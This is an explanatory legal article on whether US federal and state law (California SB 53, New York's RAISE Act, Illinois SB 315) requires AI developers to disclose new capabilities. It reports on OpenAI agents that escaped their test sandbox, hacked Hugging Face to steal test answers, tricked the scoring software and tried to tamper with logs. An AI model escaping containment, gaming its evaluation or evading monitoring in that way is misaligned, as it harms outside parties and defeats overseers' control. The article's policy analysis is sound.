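# Whether US law requires public notice of a breakthrough in artificial intelligence

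## What a duty to disclose is, and three test cases

A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to tell someone a fact without being asked. US law contains many such duties. For example, companies with publicly traded shares must report serious hacks, and every state makes companies warn people whose personal data has leaked. Whether any such duty applies to developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now matters in practice, because they learn things about their models well before anyone outside does. A company might find that its newest, unreleased model can do work that no earlier model could do, or that it shows signs of having experiences. Must the company then tell the public, and must a government agency that hears of the finding do so?

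US law has no broad requirement that AI developers publicly disclose dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September 2026 Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Narrower duties exist, and whether one applies can depend on details such as who owns the company and whether outsiders can use the model.

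### Silence is the default

American courts generally start from the position that people may keep quiet about what they know. In September 1938 a savings bank sold a man a house in Newton, Massachusetts. By his account, the bank knew that termites were destroying the building and didn't tell him, and he found out almost two years later. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected his claim even assuming all of this was true. The bank had not lied or told a half-truth, had not stopped him from investigating, and had no special relationship of trust with him. The judges admitted that his complaint had some moral appeal, but they reasoned that if the bank was liable, so was every seller who didn't disclose a hidden defect and every buyer who didn't disclose a hidden virtue. Exceptions to this rule often come from legislatures.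 Many states, for example, have since passed statutes that require home sellers to list known defects.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to securities fraud in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Chiarella worked for a financial printer and handled documents for planned corporate takeovers, with the companies' names blanked out or falsified. He worked out which companies were the targets, bought their shares before the takeovers were announced, and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him because he had not told the sellers what he knew. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that silence is fraud only if the silent person had a duty to speak, and that this duty comes from a relationship of trust, such as the one between a company's officers and its shareholders, not from merely possessing valuable information. The trial judge had in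 effect told the jury that Chiarella owed a duty "to the market as a whole", and the Court would not accept a duty that wide.

*Chiarella* interprets one antifraud provision, so it does not stop Congress or a state from creating a duty to the whole public. But it does show that courts are reluctant to infer such a duty from the importance of the information alone. An AI developer that has learned something important starts in much the same position as the printer, or a better one if it has not traded on what it knows.

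### The parts of a duty

A duty to disclose must come from a statute, a regulation, a contract or a relationship of trust. Its reach depends on who owes it and to whom, what triggers it, what that person must say and by when, and who enforces it.

The federal rule on hacks is an example of a duty to disclose. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors once they determine that it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably consider it. As Merken and Scarcella explain, the company then has four business days to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the business. The SEC enforces the rule. The duty does not apply to a company with no publicly traded securities, and it does not cover a discovery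 about what a model can do, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

Wei and Heim (2025) studied accident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and healthcare. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, gives a longer list of seven dimensions, two of which are easy to overlook.

Wei and Heim classify risks by how close they have come to causing harm. They distinguish a hazard (a condition of the system itself), a situation in which the hazard comes into contact with the outside world, a near miss, and a harm event. They count only near misses and harm events as incidents. A new capability inside a laboratory is at most a hazard on this scale, so even a very strict incident-reporting law could fail to cover it.

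The other is what the recipient does with a report. An agency might publish it, share it with other bodies, order an audit or act against the company. It might also do none of these, in which case the public learns nothing.

Wei and Heim warn that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them.

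In AI, a possible duty to disclose often fails because its trigger is not met. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents broke out of their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state incident-reporting laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Three of the four kinds of event that those laws cover require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury, and it is unclear whether the breach met the conditions for the fourth. A capability that has not yet affected anyone is even further from the trigger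 than this breach, which at least had a victim outside the company.

### Telling the public and telling someone else

Public notice means a statement that anyone can read. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of disclosure. A report to government goes to an agency, which may be required to keep it confidential. Disclosure to investors is meant for people deciding whether to buy, hold or sell a stake in the company. A listed company usually makes these disclosures in public filings, which anyone can read, but a private company can often inform only its investors.

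Proposals for AI reporting also differ on who should receive the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to government and to other developers, while independent experts in universities and civil society receive key information and advise both. That would spread knowledge well beyond one company, though not necessarily to the general public.

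The rule against false statements differs from a duty to disclose because a company can obey it by saying nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a strict cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41 percent, and an investor sued for fraud.

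The investor argued that an SEC regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind. The Court held unanimously that this was not enough. The antifraud rule at issue covers lies and half-truths, which are statements that leave out critical qualifying information. It does not cover a "pure omission", where the company simply does not speak. The SEC could still enforce its own disclosure regulation, but the investor could not use the antifraud rule to punish silence that had made none of Macquarie's actual statements misleading. (This is also why it matters who enforces a duty: the same failure can be open to action by an agency and closed to a private lawsuit.)

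An AI developer may be liable for announcing that its models cannot do something when its best model can, but a rule against false statements does not apply if the developer never raises the subject.

A company can also fully comply with a duty to disclose without informing the public. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Suppose a developer concludes that an unreleased model could give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon, and sends the office an accurate summary on schedule. The developer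 has met this duty, but the public has learned nothing, because the statute exempts the summary from California's public records law and requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

### The terms

Most of the terms also come from California's statute, and the laws of New York and Illinois largely share them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

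Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer that lets outsiders test a model has not deployed it.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. For example, a company's staff could use a model in their research for a year and never release it. Arnold and Llerena expect internal use to matter more over time because developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect that the models a company uses internally will usually be more capable than the ones it sells, and will sometimes have fewer safeguards.

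A capability jump is a large, sudden increase in what a developer's best model can do, whether or not the model is released. California's statute defines no such term. Its definitions are based on computing power, revenue and harm. The closest provision requires each large developer to publish how it sets and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### What the US regime consists of

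Under the federal approach in 2026, which officials and journalists call a light touch, the government relies on voluntary commitments and existing general laws instead of new binding rules. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) describes the plan that the White House sent to Congress in March. The plan would keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children, but would preempt (displace) state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order also disclaims any authority to require developers to get a license or advance clearance for a model, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening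 cybersecurity defenses*.

There is no federal statute on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require incident reports, and a policy framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that also calls for them. But on December 4 the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported that Congress still had no consensus on what a final law should contain. Voluntary pledges fill part of this gap, including an accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The regime also includes general laws that were not written for AI, such as the SEC's rules, the states' data-breach laws and the Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue deceptive business practices. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker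 McKenzie, lists four states that have acted on AI: California, whose law took effect in January 2026; New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027; Illinois; and Connecticut, whose narrower approach is built on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

According to Merken and Scarcella, a company that discovers alarming behavior while testing a model may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no industry-specific rule that requires disclosure.

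### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases allow each candidate duty to be checked against the same facts. In all three, the company has revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it is a large frontier developer under the state laws. It uses the model only in-house, no one has been hurt, and no data has leaked. The company is privately held, except where a stock market listing is at issue.

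**The research case.** The model can do most of the work of AI research. It can propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. This case is the clearest test of whether a capability jump alone can trigger a duty to disclose, because nothing has gone wrong and no particular person is in danger.

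**The encryption case.** The model finds a weakness in the kind of encryption that now protects bank transfers and private messages. The people who rely on it are at risk and, like the buyer of the house in Newton, have no reason to be on their guard. But the company did not make the encryption and has no dealings with most of these people, so its position is close to Chiarella's. Notice could also do damage. Disclosing that a weakness exists would let people start replacing the encryption, but disclosing how the attack works would help attackers, so a duty would have to specify what the company must say.

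**The sentience case.** Tests suggest that the model may be sentient, meaning that it may have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The tests are inconclusive, and experts might well disagree about what they show. Any harm would fall on the model, which is neither a customer nor an investor. Its suffering would not by itself count as a data breach, a loss to investors or an injury to consumers, because those happen to people or their property.

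## State laws that require a public report when a model is released

California, New York and Illinois have passed almost identically worded laws that require the developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases the model. A company that keeps its model in-house, as in the test cases, therefore does not yet owe the report.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with lawmakers and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July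 6, making Illinois the first of the three states to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### Who must publish, and what happens if they don't

The laws apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Every such developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model. Most of the other duties apply only to large frontier developers.

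Computing power is a rough measure of ability. If a developer found a way to train models that needed much less computation, it could achieve a capability jump with fewer than 10^26 operations without having to report it. The definition also covers only general-purpose models, so a program that could do nothing except break codes would probably fall outside it, however good it was. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions to the legislature every year, but its recommendations do not change the definitions by themselves.

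| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Published independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
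| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The penalties are low for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company above the $500 million line. New York's original act allowed fines ten times as high, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that passes the computing threshold must publish the basic report but faces no fine under any of the three acts if it doesn't.

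### What the report must contain

Under California's statute, as AGORA reproduces it, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website with these seven items:

- the address of the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages that the model supports
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images
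- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its own published framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- whatever else it did to follow the framework for this model

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same items. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does too, and adds only that the summaries must be machine-readable.

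No provision requires the report to describe what the model can do, although some lawyers say it must. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, says that developers must summarize the model's "capabilities, limitations, and the results of safety assessments". Only the results of safety assessments are on the statute's list. The statute does mention capabilities elsewhere, for example in the opening findings, where the legislature says that public trust would benefit from more awareness of what frontier AI can do.

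The alert is still partly right in practice, because a developer can hardly summarize the results of a risk assessment without revealing something about dangerous abilities. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety document for a coding model released in February 2026, reports that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, and that the model did not reach that level for AI self-improvement. However, OpenAI chose the categories and levels itself. A report could leave out a sudden, large improvement in mathematics or law if the developer saw no catastrophic risk in it.

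A developer must publish the report before deploying the model or at the same time, so the public may get no advance warning. The developer also doesn't have to say when it discovered an ability, which could have been a year earlier.

Developers must also publish a new report for a substantially modified version of an existing model, but each developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer might get much better results from the same model by giving it new tools or more time per problem, and this probably doesn't count as modifying the model.

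### What counts as deployment

Whether these laws require a report depends mostly on the meaning of "deploy". In California, it means to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for use, among other purposes, except where access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York's act has the same definition. Illinois's also excludes access for researching the model.

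**Use by staff only** is not deployment, because no third party has access to the model. This is true no matter how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how important their work is. The company can even sell a drug the model designed or a program it wrote, because customers get the product without getting access to the model. If a company used an unreleased model to build a successor and released only the successor, the report would be about the successor.

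None of the laws defines "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company in the same corporate group counts as one. The exclusion for development covers an outside contractor who helps train the model, but probably not one who uses it to prepare the company's accounts.

**Access for outside evaluators.** These laws don't count giving outsiders access to a model as a release if the primary purpose is evaluation. There is a good reason for this exclusion, since a developer that had to publish a report before letting anyone test its model would have less reason to allow testing. The drawback is that a testing organization may learn about a capability jump months before the public does, and the laws require neither the developer nor the tester to announce it. The word "primary" will probably cause disputes. A bank that tries out a model for a month and sends the developer its comments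 appears to be evaluating it, but that is much harder to argue if the bank is running its fraud department on the model by the second month.

In 2026 Anthropic made its model Claude Mythos Preview available to selected partners but not to the general public. Under the statute's wording, this most likely counts as deploying the model if the partners were using it for their own work, such as finding weaknesses in their own software. The definition refers to "a third party", in the singular, and requires neither a minimum number of users nor public availability. A developer might argue that a preview is a kind of evaluation. That would be a fair reading for a partner whose main job was to test the model and report back, but a partner that mainly wants its own software fixed is using the model. The Illinois exclusion would not obviously change this, since it covers research on the model and not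 research done with it.

If that reading is correct, a developer that gives a powerful model to even one paying customer must publish a report disclosing that the model exists and summarizing its catastrophic risks. This is the furthest the laws reach, and it matters because developers have reason to release their most dangerous models to a few trusted organizations first.

A developer does not have to publish a report when it gives a government agency a model to test, because testing is evaluation. An agency that uses the model for its daily work is presumably a third party like any other, so the developer would have to publish a report. However, California's statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defense contract could create such a conflict.

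### What developers must publish without a release

A large developer's frontier AI framework is the main document it must publish whether or not it releases anything. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. Two topics concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

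The public can read how a company would handle an alarming model used internally, but not whether the company has one, because the results of internal-use assessments go to state offices in confidence.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a change is the most likely public sign of an unreleased model. A company that had just built a system able to do AI research might add a new threshold for that ability, and attentive readers could guess why. But the company does not have to make the change, and the justification can be as general as "we updated our thresholds to reflect recent progress".

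Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They make the first decision about what is necessary, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois will add a check from 2028, when the independent auditor must have access to the unredacted versions. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. Like the framework, the audit is required whether or not the developer releases a model. But it assesses compliance with the statute, so a company that had followed its procedures could pass the audit without disclosing an exceptionally capable model.

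All three laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban on false statements about risk covers unreleased models, so a developer may not falsely deny that one poses a catastrophic risk, but the ban does not require the developer to disclose the risk.

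New York's law is the most likely to expand. The office that administers it, within the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is open-ended. The wording is broad enough for the office to try to require public notice of a capability jump in an unreleased model, and the act's findings favor public awareness of capabilities. But the act keeps reports on internal use confidential, and a developer could argue in court that a regulation can't force it to publish what the statute protects. The California and Illinois laws give their agencies no comparable power.

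New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to file a statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it does not have to describe any model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's law faced its first public test within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, which the law makes binding. It did not allege that the company had failed to publish a report.

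OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to keep a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in this category but, according to the Midas Project, released it without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy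 group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release.

OpenAI did nothing wrong by placing the clarification in a model's safety report if it only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the clarification changed what the framework required, SB 53 called for a revised framework and a published justification within 30 days. Outsiders could debate which it was because the framework and the safety report were both public.

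The allegation came up again after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that models which had worked on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about the newer models, but their autonomy doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. Other critics went further and argued that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on that point, but promised to publish a technical report after its review. Nolan calls the framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose what to put in it, but since January 2026 California has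 required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

This later argument shows that people can learn little about an unreleased model from a public framework. Critics could compare the July models with OpenAI's thresholds only because the attack had become public. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish which threshold its unreleased model had reached.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny investigations, and it appears to have announced no decision on GPT-5.3-Codex since. The office did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes in its caption. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's response that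 the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It is therefore still unclear whether a developer breaks SB 53 when it adopts a convenient reading of its own framework.

### No minimum standard

Johnston thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. This is an accurate description of the text, which requires each large developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't say where they should be or name any test that the developer must run.

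CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes an earlier version of the California bill that would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The final law dropped both requirements, and a developer now has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. New York's act is somewhat closer to the earlier version, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics.

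The law's defenders see its modest requirements as a strength. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that build public trust while still encouraging innovation. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the state made it mandatory. The legislature also stressed how quickly the field is moving, which is a reason to be wary of writing particular tests into a statute.

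A company that could once quietly drop a promise can now be fined for breaking it, and must publicly explain any material change. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a detailed and demanding framework can be violated in more ways than a vague one. The report at release summarizes only the assessments that the framework calls for, so a framework that requires few assessments also leads to a less informative report.

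In August 2026 OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they could break through another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would extend the law to unreleased models, but monitoring a model does not by itself inform the public about it. In September Newsom signed two more laws that set standards for AI audits and create a state registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as a way to keep companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

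### The three cases under the state laws

Even before any release, the company in each of the three cases must have a published framework, which California already requires, and must not lie about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a report on the model itself, however long it uses the model without releasing it. The requirements differ between the cases only if the company decides to release the model.

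When it releases a model, the company must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Whether these cover the model's ability to do AI research depends largely on the company's framework. The legal definition of catastrophic risk has three branches: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not list automated AI research. That ability could be relevant to the third branch, since a model that can improve AI systems might be harder to control, but a developer could reasonably disagree. The GPT-5.3-Codex document mentions self-improvement because OpenAI's framework treats it as a category. A company whose framework had no such category might comply with a report that lists "software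 development and research" among the intended uses and includes nothing else about AI research.

The definition of catastrophic risk has a gap in the encryption case. The branch on expert help covers only those four types of weapon, and the branch on cyberattacks covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the model's main danger is that a human criminal could use its discovery to rob banks, that may not be a catastrophic risk under the law, even if the damage ran to many billions of dollars. If the model could use the weakness to attack banks by itself, the risk would count, and the company would have to summarize the assessment when it released the model.

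Even then, the law requires a report on the model's risks, not on everything the model has discovered. The company could state that the model has dangerous hacking abilities without mentioning that it has broken a widely used form of encryption. The company could also redact details on grounds of public safety or national security, which would be sensible for the method of attack. As a result, a bank that read the report might not learn that it needs to replace its encryption.

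In the sentience case, the company could release the model publicly without mentioning the tests. Every branch of catastrophic risk concerns deaths and injuries among people or damage to property, and none of the seven basic items covers what a model might experience. The closest is the item on restrictions. If the company banned users from tormenting the model, it would have to list the ban in its report but not explain it.

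## Reports that state offices receive in confidence

A company that keeps a frontier model in-house does not have to publish a transparency report on it, but may still have to send a state office one of two confidential reports. One describes a critical safety incident, which the statute defines as any of four kinds of event. The other summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

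In California, both reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers submit them through a confidential portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. From January 2027, New York's reports will go to the new office within its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's will go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

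### Four kinds of incident

Under California's statute, in the copy that AGORA provides, a critical safety incident is any of these:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or unauthorized modification or removal of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that results in someone's death or bodily injury
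4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt as a result. If a model escaped and ran on someone else's servers for a month, the developer would not have to report that as a loss of control unless someone was injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk probably has to reach the high thresholds in the definition of that term, which include $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward that amount.

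Arnold and Llerena object that reports of such events would tell the government and the public little that they didn't already know. This seems right for the largest disasters, but less obviously so for a single injury, where outsiders might never learn that an AI model was involved.

Only the fourth category can apply when no one has been harmed, and all of its conditions must be met. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so lying to a customer or a stranger is not enough. The deception must occur outside an evaluation meant to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

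The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because safety researchers often set up situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and a company that ran many such tests would otherwise have to file many reports. But it could also let a company collect strong laboratory evidence that its model deceives people without ever having to report it as an incident.

### Deadlines and contents

| | California | New York | Illinois |
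|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report goes to | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

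California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the statute doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises companies to adopt their own definition. An engineer may see strange activity weeks before anyone concludes that a model was deceiving the company, and a developer would presumably prefer to count from the later date. In New York, a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion, because under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

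The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so a newly discovered ability does not trigger it, however alarming. In New York, a developer that has warned the police must still report to the state office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The incident report can be very short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could easily leave open: how hard the model's test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

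### The Hugging Face breach

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known test of these definitions so far. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their hacking ability accurately. Around 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody reported physical injuries and the financial damage was small, so the attack falls outside the three categories that require harm, including loss of control, even if OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents.

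Arnold and Llerena analyzed the fourth category in July, before outsiders knew much about what the agents had done, and concluded that a duty to report was arguable at best.

The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

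On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the outside groups' findings that the agents had worked together to trick the software that scored the test and had tried to tamper with logs. A scoring program is arguably not one of the developer's "controls", but logs are a basic part of monitoring. This condition therefore looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

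**The context of an evaluation.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not even contemplated an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

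Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage described in the statute. It showed that the models could carry out an attack by themselves, which makes worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in AI.

There is a reasonable argument that the condition was met, because it concerns risk, not harm that has already happened. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both on a small scale, which arguably made a much larger attack look more likely than before. However, the deception has to occur "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, and tampering with logs to cheat on a test doesn't obviously do so. The statute also provides no baseline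 for judging whether a risk has increased. A court could probably rule either way on this condition, so it is uncertain whether the duty applies, even after the August findings.

State officials took a firmer view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before the findings about the logs came out, so his statement doesn't show whether those findings would have changed his conclusion.

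At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said he could not yet give the breach a definite legal or policy classification because the company was still investigating, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). KQED noted that an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. That is not the same as filing a critical safety incident report, though it may have been a useful warning. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed such a report as a precaution. If it did, Cal OES could keep the report secret.

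Much of what the public knows about the breach came from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from outside groups that OpenAI chose to let investigate. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let the outside groups examine only 18 days of activity, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

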